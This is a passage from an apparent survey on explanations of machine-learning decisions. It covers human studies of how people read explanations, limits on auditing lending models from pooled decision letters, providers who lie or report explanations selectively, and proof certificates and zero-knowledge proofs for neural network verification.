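### Parts of images

Schuessler and Weiß (2019), in *Minimalistic Explanations*, showed twenty researchers small parts of photographs of everyday objects and asked them to name the object. Volunteers selected some of the parts by hand, and LIME selected the others to explain a network's classification. Schuessler and Weiß call the parts anchors, but neither the Anchors program nor a verifier produced them. The fifteen people who returned their questionnaires recognised 76 percent of the objects when the part explained a correct label and 19 percent when it explained a wrong one.

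The result suggests that people can recognise an object from very little of the image. It does not show that the same parts were sufficient for the network, because nobody checked this. Participants also trusted the classifier less when a part explained a wrong label, but Schuessler and Weiß had marked which labels were wrong, so the ratings do not show that people could detect errors from the explanations.

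The paper's abstract states that trust ratings were 79 percent higher for explanations made by people. That figure matches the difference between the average ratings for correct labels (3.89) and wrong labels (2.17). Parts selected by people were rated 3.83 and parts selected by the algorithm 2.99, a difference of 28 percent.

One volunteer mistook a bottle opener for a key and, to explain why, circled several overlapping areas that mattered because of their arrangement. A plain set of pixels cannot show why the arrangement mattered. A list of features has the same limitation, because it identifies facts that settle the decision without showing how the model combines them.

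An explanation that is sufficient for a network can also be meaningless to a person. Carter and colleagues reported in 2021 that image classifiers remained confident even with 95 percent of an image masked, although people could make out nothing meaningful in the remaining pixels. Those pixels had to preserve the decision only when the others were blank, which is a much weaker requirement than preserving it for every value the others could take. When Bassan and colleagues tested an earlier method by Carter's group, at most a quarter of its explanations were sufficient within the radius they used.

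A verifier would reject the insufficient sets, but it would not make the remaining ones look familiar. Ignatiev and his co-authors explained a digit by the bottom of the picture, and their explanation was provably sufficient but gave a reader no reasonable hint. An auditor may find such an explanation useful as evidence that the network relies on something odd. She might also dismiss it as a fault in the explanation program, though a proof would give her a reason not to.

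### Explanations built from logic

The deletion procedure is based on the assumption that removing unneeded features improves an explanation. Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026) tested a similar assumption in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*. Their participants learned to tell which flowers have a scent, which cacti grow slowly and which mushrooms are tolerant. For each kind, they saw two examples with explanations derived from a logic program, then classified six new specimens without explanations.

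One group saw full explanations. A second group's explanations left out details that made no difference in any of the cases considered, such as spiky leaves when every flower had them. A third group's explanations merged details that had the same effect, such as two habitats described as "water or mud". A fourth group's explanations did both. Leaving out a detail resembles letting a feature vary within a restricted set of permitted inputs, while merging details resembles giving a range instead of an exact value.

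| Explanation | Participants | Accuracy compared with full explanations | Answer time compared with full explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details left out | 15 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Details merged | 19 | Higher (p = 0.009) | No significant difference |
| Both | 44 | Higher (p = 0.016) | Shorter (p = 0.018) |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the type of explanation had no effect. Saribatur and colleagues conclude that leaving details out reduces mental effort, but only the group with both changes was significantly faster, so the experiment did not show a benefit from leaving details out alone. It could easily have missed one, because only 15 people were in the group with just that change, and the full explanations may already have been simple enough.

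The evidence for merging is also modest. The p-value of 0.009 does not seem to account for the six possible comparisons among the four groups. Multiplying it by six, the simplest correction, gives 0.054, just above the usual limit of 0.05. The paper also reports 99 participants, but its four groups add up to 97. If the benefit is real, it favours explanations that state ranges over those that merely list fewer features.

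*In the Heart of the Beholder*, a 2026 report by Borgwardt, Hirsch and colleagues, describes an experiment on description logic, a family of formal languages for defining concepts and deriving what follows from the definitions. In it, 63 computer science students judged whether statements followed from short descriptions of pizzas or films. One group first saw a counterexample to a similar statement, another saw extra assumptions that would have made the similar statement follow, and a third saw no explanation. (The report calls these assumptions "abduction", in a different sense from "abductive explanation".) The groups' average scores were 21.5, 20.8 and 21.2 out of 24, respectively, and did not differ significantly.

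This is weak evidence against counterexamples. The tasks were so easy that even students without explanations had little room to improve, and the study had fewer than the 158 participants Borgwardt and colleagues had planned for. In separate interviews with 18 regular users of software for such definitions, most preferred either kind of explanation to none.

Another experiment used proofs that participants could unfold step by step. Each of the 95 participants studied two proofs set in invented worlds, after watching a video with background knowledge about one of these worlds. The video did not significantly reduce the number of steps they opened, the time they took or the difficulty they reported. Seven people who knew some logic then repeated the study and answered questions about it. This follow-up showed that participants could pass the comprehension test from the wording alone, without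 looking at the proof. Some also opened steps that the video had covered because they doubted it.

These participants could inspect every step of the argument. Someone who receives a sufficient explanation normally learns only that a proof exists, so she cannot resolve her doubts by reading the proof.

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested how well people check formal statements. They asked 62 people to read rules written in a temporal logic and judge whether the rules would keep an agent in a capture-the-flag game out of harm and let it complete its task. Participants answered correctly 45 percent of the time on average. They tended to approve the rules, so they were more accurate on valid rules than on invalid ones. People familiar with formal methods were especially prone to overconfidence.

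The accuracy figure probably doesn't apply to lists of features, which are much easier to read than temporal logic. The tendency to approve might still apply, and it would be a serious problem for an auditor, who has to notice what a formal guarantee doesn't rule out.

### Reading too much into an explanation

In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues tested whether people recognise the limits of explanations that are true of the model. They trained a decision tree and a logistic regression model on diabetes data with seven features. Both models are simple enough to explain without approximation, so any misunderstanding came from the reader or the presentation rather than from a false explanation.

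The 200 participants saw four kinds of explanation: a chart of each feature's overall importance, a plot of how the decision changes with two features, a counterfactual explanation, and the model itself. For each explanation, they judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to determine whether one of the statements was true, but not the other.

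When the explanation gave enough information to judge a statement, participants answered correctly 85 percent of the time with the plot, 68 percent with the importance chart, 53 percent with the counterfactual and 50 percent with the model. They did much worse when the right answer was "cannot infer". The counterfactual had the best result, with only 39 percent answering correctly. Overall, participants chose "cannot infer" fewer than two times in eight, although it was right four times. For the importance chart and the model, those who wrongly inferred something were also significantly more confident than those who recognised that they could not.

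People with more education were better at recognising these limits, but neither a technical background nor knowledge of machine learning made a significant difference. Xuan and colleagues also conclude that explanations mislead more when they are easier to understand, but their results support this less clearly. Participants found the model itself hard to understand, yet they did not recognise its limits significantly more often than the limits of the two easiest explanations.

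People are prone to similar mistakes with sufficient explanations. Suppose the approved group member in the lending example receives a letter stating that her high income and clean record guarantee approval, regardless of her other details. The statements below follow Xuan and colleagues' format.

| Statement | Correct answer from the letter alone | In the actual model |
|---|---|---|
| An applicant outside the group with a high income and a clean record would also be approved | True | True |
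| Without her high income, she would have been refused | Cannot infer | False, because she belongs to the group |
| Her income counts for more than her group membership | Cannot infer | False, because the two are interchangeable |
| Group membership never affects the model's decisions | Cannot infer | False |

The last mistake matters most to an auditor. If {A, B} is subset-minimal, 36 decision rules remain possible, and only two of them ignore P completely. The other 34 treat at least one pair of applicants differently because of P. These counts are not probabilities, since lenders do not choose their rules at random.

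Xuan and colleagues recommend stating an explanation's limits explicitly. For example, a lender could add that the letter does not show whether group membership affects other applicants. Whether readers would pay attention to this statement needs testing.

### Trust and the word "proven"

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), as described by Xuan and colleagues, created explanations to disguise a model's unfairness and tested whether domain experts would then believe the model was fair. They found that such explanations could manipulate the experts' trust.

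Proofs would rule out some of this deception, but a lender could still deceive people by choosing a true explanation that leaves out the protected feature. The experiment doesn't show whether such an explanation raises trust as much as a false one, which an auditor of provable explanations would need to know.

The word "proven" might worsen both over-interpretation and misplaced trust. A reader could easily but wrongly conclude that the lender has proved the decision correct or the model fair. Siu and colleagues' participants leaned towards approving formal statements even without that label. The word might also have no effect, or it might prompt some readers to check more carefully, as a few of Borgwardt and colleagues' participants did when they doubted the video. The searches found no experiment on the word's effect, so these possibilities are conjectures.

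### What an explanation cannot reveal about errors

An auditor who avoids all these mistakes may still be unable to tell whether a decision was wrong. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, distinguish between understanding what the model decides, what the correct decision would be, and where the two differ. They argue that explanations can help people understand the model's decisions but cannot reveal its errors unless the reader knows something about the task.

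The argument has three steps.

1. A program computes the explanation from the model and the input, without access to the correct answer.
2. For someone who has the model's decision, the explanation therefore adds no information about the correct answer. This step assumes that the decision is already the best the model can offer, so the explanation contains nothing that could improve it.
3. A reader who knows nothing about the task can do no better than accept the decision, with or without an explanation.

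Chen and colleagues imagine an alien who understands no human language and has to sort texts by topic. If an explanation highlights the word "basketball", the alien can learn that the model associates this word with sports, but not whether the association is right. A human reader can judge that because she knows what basketball is.

A proof does not change this, since it makes the explanation more reliable about the model but adds nothing about the correct answer. To judge whether a lender wrongly refused someone, an auditor still needs to know something about who repays loans. This limit matters less for discrimination, because the law forbids P from affecting the decision, and an explanation of the model can help her check whether it does.

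Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 242 people predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw the person's age and education, a model's prediction, and the feature that was supposedly most important for that prediction. For 106 participants, the features were labeled only A and B, which left them knowing little about the task. This group agreed with the model 71 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for the others.

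Seventy of the others believed, as Chen and colleagues had expected, that income rises with both age and education and that education matters more. They agreed with 91 percent of predictions when both the prediction and the feature highlighted in the explanation fitted these views, and with 84 percent when only the prediction did. When the prediction went against their views, they agreed only 22 to 25 percent of the time. The prediction therefore affected agreement far more than the explanation did.

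The experiment used artificial cases and measured agreement, not accuracy, so it does not show that people with knowledge of the task make better decisions. Chen and colleagues present it as supporting evidence, not a direct test of their theorems. For audits, the experiment raises the possibility that people judge a model mainly by whether its decisions look right and pay little attention to the reasons.

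### An experiment that would settle the matter for auditors

A decisive experiment would ask professional auditors to find discrimination already known to the researchers. The researchers could train several lending models with about ten features each, few enough for a verifier to settle every question about the models. P would change the decision for some applicants in half of the models and for none in the other half. For each model, all auditors would see the same sample of decisions and have the same amount of time. They would then answer "yes", "no" or "cannot tell" to whether the model depends on P, and rate their confidence.

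Comparing six groups would separate the effect of the proof from the effect of the word.

| Group | What auditors receive besides the decisions | Description of the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | None |
| 2 | Anchors rules | Neutral |
| 3 | Anchors rules | "Proven" |
| 4 | Provably sufficient explanations | Neutral |
| 5 | Provably sufficient explanations | "Proven" |
| 6 | Permission to query the model | None |

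The label in group 3 would be false, so the researchers would have to correct it afterwards. Without this group, they could not tell whether auditors respond to the quality of an explanation or only to its label.

The experiment should also include a dishonest provider. For some of the discriminating models, the provider would test P first, so that the provable explanations omit it whenever possible, and for the others he would test it last. The most important measure would be how often auditors wrongly clear a discriminating model, because a selective provider wants them to make this error. The researchers would also need to count false accusations, since an auditor who accuses every lender would never miss a case.

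Auditors' responses to statements like those in the lending table would show why they make mistakes. Group 1 should respond to the statements too, because people could pass Borgwardt and colleagues' comprehension test without the proof. The researchers should also follow that team's advice to run a pilot to check that the tasks are neither too easy nor too hard, supervise the participants, and check whether they noticed and understood the label. Following Chen and colleagues, the researchers should record beforehand what each auditor expects a fair lending model to do.

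Recruitment would be the main obstacle. If each auditor judged one discriminating model, the study would need about 90 auditors per group, or more than 500 in total, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in wrongful clearances from 50 to 30 percent at the 5 percent significance level. Having each auditor judge several models would reduce this number. Students could help test the materials, but their results might not hold for professionals who investigate lenders.

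The results would show that provable explanations help if group 4 wrongly cleared fewer models than groups 1 and 2 without making more false accusations. If the advantage appeared only with the honest provider, auditors would need control over the testing order before they could rely on the explanations. If groups 3 and 5 wrongly cleared more models than groups 2 and 4, that would be a reason to keep the word "proven" out of the letters. If group 6 did best, that would support Bordt and his co-authors' view that an auditor who can query the model does not need the provider's explanations.

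## What an outsider can check from decisions and explanations alone

Someone who fully understands an explanation may still be unable to tell whether it is true. Applicants who pool their rejection letters, or a journalist who collects them, see only the decisions and the reasons the lender gave. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg worked out how many such cases an auditor needs to judge whether the explanations are true of the model.

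### The framework

The auditor receives a random sample of people from the population, each with a decision and an explanation. An explanation consists of a region of inputs and a simple rule that predicts the model's decisions there. For a sufficient explanation, the region contains everyone who shares the listed feature values, and the rule predicts the same decision for all of them. Two quantities describe how such an explanation performs:

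- local loss = the share of people in the region for whom the rule predicts the wrong decision
- local mass = the share of the population that falls in the region

Suppose the eight profiles in the lending example are equally common. The false claim that {B} is sufficient for approval has a local mass of 1/2 and a local loss of 1/4. The true claim that {A, B} is sufficient has a local mass of 1/4 and zero local loss. A provably sufficient explanation always has zero local loss if the permitted inputs include all real people.

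The auditor picks a threshold γ, say 10 percent, and estimates how many people received an explanation with a local loss of at least γ. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prefer this to an average loss because a few terrible explanations and many mediocre ones can produce the same average.

An audit of this kind works well when the regions are large. If the lender tells approved applicants that a clean record was enough, one person in eight is a counterexample, because the model refuses people outside the group who have a clean record but no high income. A random sample of 20 people has a 93 percent chance of including at least one counterexample.

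### How many cases the auditor needs

To show when an audit can succeed, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg describe an auditor who splits her sample in two. For each explanation in the first part, she looks in the second part for people who fall in its region and counts how often the rule is wrong about them. She ignores explanations with too few such people and reports the share of the rest whose loss exceeds γ. Let λ be the smallest local mass of any explanation, and let t be the error she tolerates, both in the reported share and, as a proportion, in the threshold. Apart from constant and logarithmic factors, this many people are enough:

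1/t² + 1/(λγ²t²)

No other method can do much better in general. For every method, there is a model with a set of explanations on which it fails at least one time in three if the sample is no larger than

c / (t · λ^(1 − c′t)),

where c and c′ are constants. When t is small, both bounds grow roughly as 1/λ, so halving the local mass roughly doubles the number of people needed.

If the local mass is one in a trillion, the tolerance is 0.01 and the threshold is 10 percent, the constants in the proof imply that an auditor would need a sample of at least about 4 billion people, half the world's population. The formula for a sufficient sample gives about 10¹⁸ people, and no auditor could collect even the smaller sample.

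The lower bound applies only when t is below 1/48, γ is below 1/3 and λ is below t², so it doesn't cover local masses above about one in 2,300. It also requires the data to include a continuous feature, such as body weight, for which practically no two people have exactly the same value. The bound is for the hardest combination of model and explanations, which may be much harder than a typical one.

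A simplified version of the proof shows why this is difficult. Suppose every explanation predicts approval, and the regions are so small that none contains more than one person from the sample. In one scenario, the model refuses 10 percent of the people in every region. In another, it refuses 20 percent in half of the regions and nobody in the rest. With a threshold of 15 percent, no explanation is bad in the first scenario and half are bad in the second, but the auditor sees 10 percent refusals in both and can't tell them apart.

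Pairs of people in the same region would help the auditor tell the scenarios apart, because the model refuses both members in 1 percent of pairs in the first scenario and 2 percent in the second. To prevent this, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg mix many different refusal rates so that pairs, triples and larger groups also look the same in both scenarios. With a tolerance of 0.01, even 23 people in one region give her no information about which scenario is real. She needs a sample large enough for some region to contain at least 24, which takes nearly 1/λ people.

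### How small the regions are

Each feature an explanation fixes excludes the people with a different value. If the features are yes/no, independent and balanced, each one halves the region. The last two columns of this table give the approximate sample size the auditor needs to expect one match, meaning a person who falls in the region of someone else's explanation. The last column assumes that all explanations fix the same features.

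| Features fixed | Local mass | Sample for a match with one particular explanation | Sample for a match between any two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 32 | 9 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 1,024 | 46 |
| 20 | 1 in 1 million | 1 million | 1,450 |
| 40 | 1 in 1.1 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 1.5 million |

These figures illustrate only local mass. The lower bound assumes a continuous feature, so it does not apply to data that consist entirely of yes/no features. But an explanation that fixes the exact value of a continuous feature is even harder to audit, because its region has probability zero. In practice, rounded incomes would produce a few matches, and explanations that state ranges would produce many more.

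Real features are unbalanced and correlated, so pooled letters protect unusual applicants least. Suppose there are ten independent features, and nine people in ten share the common value of each. The region of an applicant with all ten common values then contains 35 percent of the population, while that of an applicant with all ten rare values contains one person in ten billion.

A better explanation method cannot always enlarge the regions. If a model approves applicants who have an even number of yes answers, every sufficient explanation must include every feature. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove something similar for explanations that approximate a model with a straight boundary. In their example, an explanation of certain points is either wrong about at least a sixth of its region or has a tiny local mass, less than one in a billion with 20 features.

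### Proven and invented explanations

The explanations in the lower-bound proof predict approval for everyone, including people the model has refused. No auditor would accept one as a sufficient explanation. An auditor also doesn't need to estimate a loss, because a sufficient explanation allows no exceptions, so one person it covers who got a different decision refutes it. The auditor's task is therefore easier than the bound suggests. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg mention that Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) used this kind of check for discrete data, testing whether people with identical explanations also get identical decisions.

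The last column of the table shows what she gains. If a lender invents all his explanations and each fixes the same 40 features, the first match should appear among about 1.5 million letters rather than a trillion. The match exposes him only if the two people got different decisions. If he invents the explanation in just one letter, she again needs about a trillion letters.

The lender can also check each letter against the records of all his applicants before sending it, to make sure none of them contradicts it. Almost any invented explanation with 40 features will pass, because hardly anyone shares all 40 values with someone else. Auditors who collect letters from the same applicants then cannot refute the explanation, though a future applicant's decision might.

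An auditor who sees only decisions and explanations therefore cannot tell a proven explanation from an invented one when the regions are this small. Suppose the model refused an applicant because of feature P, but the letter lists 40 other features as sufficient for the refusal. An approved applicant with the same 40 values and a different P would show that the letter is false, but probably no such applicant exists. A verifier would have found this counterexample without a real applicant, but the auditor cannot tell whether the lender ran a verifier.

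Groups of users can sometimes audit explanations of small models without more access to the model, although Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that they never can. They themselves expect Anchors rules to be auditable on tabular data with few features. Provable explanations for the German credit data fixed nine features on average. If these were balanced and independent yes/no features, an explanation that fixed nine would cover one person in 512, and a few thousand letters would be enough for a reasonable test. Users can't audit image classifiers this way, because the explanations fix a hundred pixels or more.

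### Asking the provider questions

An auditor who can choose her own queries can test any input without waiting for a suitable person to turn up. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) examines how much explanations help her. It assumes that the provider truthfully returns a decision and an explanation for any input she submits. She knows the type of model but not its parameters, and wants to find out whether two inputs that differ only in P ever get different decisions. Without explanations, she can test random pairs of such inputs. If at least 1 percent of pairs get different decisions, testing 299 pairs gives her at least a 95 percent chance of finding one.

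Counterfactual explanations can reduce this to a single query if the model is linear, meaning it compares a weighted sum of the features with a threshold. The closest input with a different decision then lies straight across the decision boundary, so each feature changes in proportion to its weight. If P does not change, its weight is zero.

The numerical lending model approves an applicant when 2B + A + P is at least 2.5. For an applicant with all three features, the closest refusals lie just beyond A = 0.75, B = 0.5 and P = 0.75. The change in P shows that the model uses it, and the change in B is twice the change in A or P, which shows that B counts twice as much as either.

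The theorem requires continuous features, which seriously limits its use in lending, where an applicant either belongs to the protected group or does not. If the counterfactual has to describe a possible applicant, the closest refusal in this example differs only in B. She would then be told in the letter that she would have been refused if she had recently defaulted, and the auditor would see no sign of P.

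Anchors help the auditor much less in the worst case, even if their rules have no exceptions. Yadav and colleagues consider linear models with a threshold of zero. Multiplying all of an applicant's features by the same positive number never changes such a model's decision, whatever its weights. A provider can therefore truthfully offer the set of all these multiples as the region, and the auditor learns nothing beyond the decision. She needs about as many queries as she would without explanations, and that number grows in proportion to the number of features. This region is a ray, although Yadav and colleagues define an anchor's region as a box. The conclusion still holds, because a box that contains only the applicant would be just as uninformative.

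Typical anchors were more helpful in the experiments. The auditor received up to 30 extra points from a fixed-size box around each query. On census data about income, these points let her estimate the model's weights equally well with fewer than half as many queries. The provider in this experiment had no reason to choose unhelpful boxes.

They also tested decision trees, using the path that leads to a decision as its explanation. Their auditor changes a feature on the path to reach another branch and stops when P appears. The table shows the average number of queries for the deepest trees.

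| Data | Nodes in the tree | Queries with paths | Queries with random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (adult) | 1,158 | 10 | 160 |
| Forest cover | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |
| Credit default | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |

These savings risk false accusations, because P can appear on a path without affecting any decision. A subset-minimal sufficient explanation avoids this error because it includes P only if the decisions depend on P.

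### Whether the worst case applies to subset-minimal explanations

*XAudit* does not cover subset-minimal sufficient explanations. Its worst case for anchors depends on the provider being free to choose the region, and the definition of a subset-minimal explanation gives the provider much less freedom to do that.

If a linear model's features can take any value, an auditor can learn whether the model depends on P from one truthful, subset-minimal sufficient explanation of any input, just as they could from a counterfactual. Any feature with a nonzero weight, if left free, could move far enough to change the decision, so a sufficient explanation must list every feature the model uses, and a subset-minimal one lists only those.

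The answer changes if each free feature can move only within a small radius. For an applicant far from the threshold, the explanation is empty, and the auditor learns only that no small change would alter the decision. A counterfactual for the same applicant would still reveal the weights.

With yes/no features, a subset-minimal explanation always gives the auditor information beyond the decision, though how much this helps depends on the model. If the explanation leaves a feature out, she learns the decision for at least one other input. If it lists every feature, she learns that changing any one of them alone would change the decision.

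Suppose a model has P and 20 other yes/no features and approves exactly one of the roughly two million possible profiles. Only one pair of profiles that differ in P alone gets different decisions, so random testing could take about a million pairs to show that P matters. With explanations, an auditor needs at most 21 queries. Each refusal has a subset-minimal explanation consisting of one feature in which the applicant differs from the approved profile. The auditor changes that feature and queries the model again, until an explanation includes P. This works even if the provider avoids P whenever he can.

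Now suppose the model approves applicants with an even number of yes answers among the 20 other features, except that P changes the decision for one combination of these features. For every other combination, the provider can truthfully list all 20 features and leave out P. Each of these explanations covers just two profiles, which differ only in P. The auditor may have to query all 1,048,576 combinations, half as many queries as she would need without explanations.

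The worst case therefore carries over to yes/no features, but for a different reason. With anchors, an unhelpful provider can make an audit of a simple linear model as slow as one without explanations. With subset-minimal explanations, this example needed a very unusual model as well as an unhelpful provider. The lending model lies in between. If the provider always tests P first, two of the eight profiles have an explanation that includes P, so the auditor learns as much from one query as from testing one pair.

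### Sufficient and counterfactual explanations compared

A counterfactual that is truly the closest one has a property similar to minimality. If it changes P along with other features, restoring P's original value gives an input closer to the applicant, so that input must get the original decision. The counterfactual and that input differ only in P but get different decisions, which proves that the model depends on P.

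| | Subset-minimal sufficient explanation | Closest counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| It includes P | The model depends on P | The model depends on P |
| It omits P | P may still matter outside the region | P may still matter farther from the applicant |
| What refutes it | One input in the region with a different decision | The same decision for the changed input, or a closer input with a different one |
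| What confirms it by query | Tests of all combinations of the free features, and a counterexample for each listed one | One query for the different decision, and a search of all closer inputs |
| What sampled cases can test | The guarantee, if other people fall in the region | Very little, unless someone matches the changed input |

When the provider is truthful, counterfactuals seem better for finding out whether a roughly linear model with continuous features uses P. Sufficient explanations are better suited to pooled letters, because they also apply to other people, whose decisions can contradict them.

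An applicant can also test a counterfactual explanation by doing what it says. In Hinns and colleagues' example, Alice gets a raise, works two more years, reapplies and gets the loan. Her success confirms what Bob told her but doesn't reveal that he left her gender out of the explanation.

### When the provider lies

The single-query audit depends entirely on the provider's honesty. In the numerical example, a dishonest lender could claim that the closest refusal changes only B, to just below 0.25. The model would refuse that input, so one query would seem to confirm the claim. To refute it, the auditor has to find a refused input closer to the applicant. Yadav and colleagues suggest sampling closer inputs, but note that showing that no closer input changes the decision can be computationally hard.

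Checking an anchor can take more work than auditing without it. Their formula requires about 18,400 queries to estimate a rule's precision to within one percentage point with 95 percent confidence, while random testing of P requires 299 pairs. They therefore recommend auditing without explanations if the provider is likely to lie. This supports Bordt and his co-authors' case for querying the model directly.

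Sufficient explanations are easier to refute. If at least 1 percent of the region an explanation covers gets a different decision, 299 random queries from that region will include an exception with 95 percent probability. But this tests only one explanation, and a sample without exceptions doesn't prove that none exist.

Selective reporting is harder to detect than lying. Hinns and colleagues simulated a provider who claims to choose the counterfactuals with the fewest changes but secretly avoids those that change sex, relationship or marital status. An auditor with the provider's complete code found no discrepancies in the first ten cases and eight in the first hundred. Hinns and colleagues also prove that an auditor who has only the explanations cannot detect selective reporting if there are no restrictions on the model or method.

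A provider who promises the smallest sufficient explanation can still choose between {A, B} and {B, P}, which are the same size. Sufficient explanations also allow a stricter rule, which requires the provider to follow a published testing order with a verifier that settles every question. Each decision then has exactly one correct explanation, and any other is proof that the provider broke the rule. However, an auditor can't detect the breach by pooling letters, because rerunning the procedure requires the model.

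All of this assumes that the auditor sees the model's real decisions. Yadav and colleagues concede that if the provider uses another model to answer every query, the auditor cannot detect it from the answers. The provider might also report the model's response to a different input, and *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses this trick as a test case for how much access auditors need.

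Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested their defence, a secret set of up to 5,000 cases with known outcomes, on employment records and photographs of celebrities. Platforms could often hide a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. The gap they could hide fell towards zero as the number of cases grew when the task was to recognise smiles, but not on the other tasks. Models make many ordinary errors on those tasks, and altered answers are hard to distinguish from them.

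Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* that a provider can hide an excess gap of one percentage point by changing two answers out of 400, if both groups are the same size. If the auditor knows the model's real answers to five of the 400 queries, and each of those queries has an 80 percent chance of going unnoticed by the provider, she catches the provider about 2 percent of the time.

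Their remedy is to make the provider answer 2,000 queries without knowing which 400 the auditor will read. By their formula, the provider can pass with 95 percent probability by changing 220 answers, which raises the chance of detection to 37 percent. But fewer changes might be enough, and in this example the formula works only if the regulator tolerates a gap of at least 21 percentage points. In their calculations for real datasets, hiding which queries the auditor would read often roughly doubled the chance of detection, but it remained very small when one group made up only 8 percent of the data.

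The same method could cover explanations if the provider had to record one for each of the 2,000 queries. The auditor could then include applicants whose letters she already has and compare those letters with the recorded explanations. This would catch a provider who changes his explanations for the audit, but not one who sends the same false explanation to everyone. Audits by several parties carry a further risk because the platform may act through a colluding auditor, as *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) points out.

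Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) note in *ExpProof* that many of these problems persist even if the explanation method is completely faithful to the model, because the provider can still swap models. They use cryptographic proofs, which an outsider can check without seeing the model.

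## Proofs that an auditor can check without seeing the model

An auditor who has the model's weights (the numbers set during training) can run a verifier herself to check whether the features in the lender's explanation guarantee the decision, so she doesn't need cryptography. Her result still depends on the verifier being correct and the lender using the same model for real applicants.

### What the auditor trusts when she reruns the verifier

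Verifiers are complicated programs. Two leading ones have about 20,000 lines of code each, according to *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2025). Competitions have exposed verifiers that declared a property proven even though a counterexample existed.

Computers also round numbers, and *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) showed that many verifiers did not model this rounding accurately. The paper presents an efficient way to search for inputs that refute a complete verifier's claims about an already trained network, and a way to build networks that mislead an incomplete verifier.

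Even a verifier that controls its own rounding errors may check a slightly different network from the one in use. The deployed network also rounds, and its result depends on the precision and order of its calculations. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, but (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect and exploit such differences, and these networks misled every verifier tested.

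If the lender is honest, rounding should matter only for applicants whose scores are very close to the threshold, and the auditor can ask for a proof with a safety margin. A dishonest lender could in principle build a network that discriminates under the lender's own arithmetic but not under the verifier's. A safety margin would not prevent this, because the lender can design the network to amplify a tiny rounding difference by any amount.

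Under a time limit, an auditor with a slower computer may have to leave more features undecided than the lender did, and so get a longer explanation from the same model and testing order. This difference is not evidence of cheating. She can avoid it by checking the lender's explanation instead of computing her own. For that she needs a proof that the listed features are sufficient and, for each feature, a counterexample showing that the others alone are insufficient.

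### Certificates that a small program can check

Counterexamples are easy to check by running the model. Checking that none exists is harder, so researchers have made verifiers produce a certificate, a record of the proof that a much simpler program can check.

The numerical lending model approves an applicant when 2B + A + P is at least 2.5. Suppose the lender claims that {A, B} is sufficient for someone with A = B = 1. We can prove this by multiplying B = 1, A = 1 and P ≥ 0 by 2, 1 and 1, then adding the results. The score is at least 3, so the model cannot refuse. The certificate consists of the three multipliers. Finding suitable multipliers for a large model can take a long search, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition.

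A network of ReLU units becomes linear once we fix which units are active, meaning that their input is positive. A certificate for such a network is a tree of cases with multipliers at the end of each branch. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, give an example with two inputs, x₁ between 2 and 3 and x₂ between −1 and 1. One unit receives x₁ − x₂. A second unit receives −2 times the first unit's output, and its output is the network's output. The claim is that this output never lies between 0.25 and 0.5.

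- If the first unit is inactive, x₁ − x₂ is at most 0. But it is at least 2 − 1 = 1.
- If the first unit is active and the second inactive, the output is 0, which is below 0.25.
- If both are active, the second unit's input is at least 0. But it equals −2(x₁ − x₂), which is at most −2.

Every case ends in a contradiction, so the claim is true.

Isac and colleagues added certificates to Marabou, a widely used verifier, and tested it on networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. Of 180 queries, 113 ended with a claim that no counterexample exists. Writing the certificates added 5.7 percent to the running time on average, and checking them was usually much faster than solving the query. Of the certificates' more than 1.46 million branches, 77 failed the check. The verifier's reasoning contained errors in these branches, but a more precise solver confirmed that the conclusion was right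 in all 77.

Marabou simplifies each query before it starts recording the certificate, so an error at that stage would go unnoticed. The checker is also a program that someone has to trust. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) rewrote it in a language with a built-in theorem prover, which let them prove it correct. Size is another obstacle, because the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of units (*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, 2025).

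Duong and colleagues keep certificates small by recording the cases but not the multipliers. Their checker, which has about 800 lines of code, solves each case again with a commercial linear-programming solver, so the auditor has to trust that solver. They tested it on 400 problems with 16 networks of up to 1.7 million parameters. The checker confirmed 93.7 percent of the proofs from one verifier and 99.4 percent of those from another. On 54 problems that Marabou had solved, its slowest check took 38 seconds, compared with 785 seconds for Marabou's own checker.

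For an explanation that lists nine features, an auditor would need one certificate and nine counterexamples, but the checker needs the model's weights. The auditor would not need certificates for the intermediate steps of the deletion procedure, because if the final set is sufficient, so is every larger set that the procedure passed through.

### What ExpProof proves about a hidden model

*Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a conflict between verification and privacy. A verifier needs full access to the model and the input data, but privacy rules and intellectual property increasingly restrict access to both. Two cryptographic tools help to resolve this conflict. The provider publishes a commitment, a short value that reveals nothing about the model's weights, and cannot later find different weights that match it. A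 zero-knowledge proof then lets an outsider check that a statement about the committed weights is true without learning anything else about them.

ExpProof, the system by Yadav and colleagues, uses both tools for LIME explanations. With a bank as the provider, it works as follows.

1. The bank commits to its weights and to a secret random number. The architecture of the network is public. The settings of LIME are either public or part of the commitment.
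2. An applicant sends her data together with a random number of her own.
3. The sum of the two random numbers determines which artificial applicants LIME will test, so neither side can choose convenient ones.
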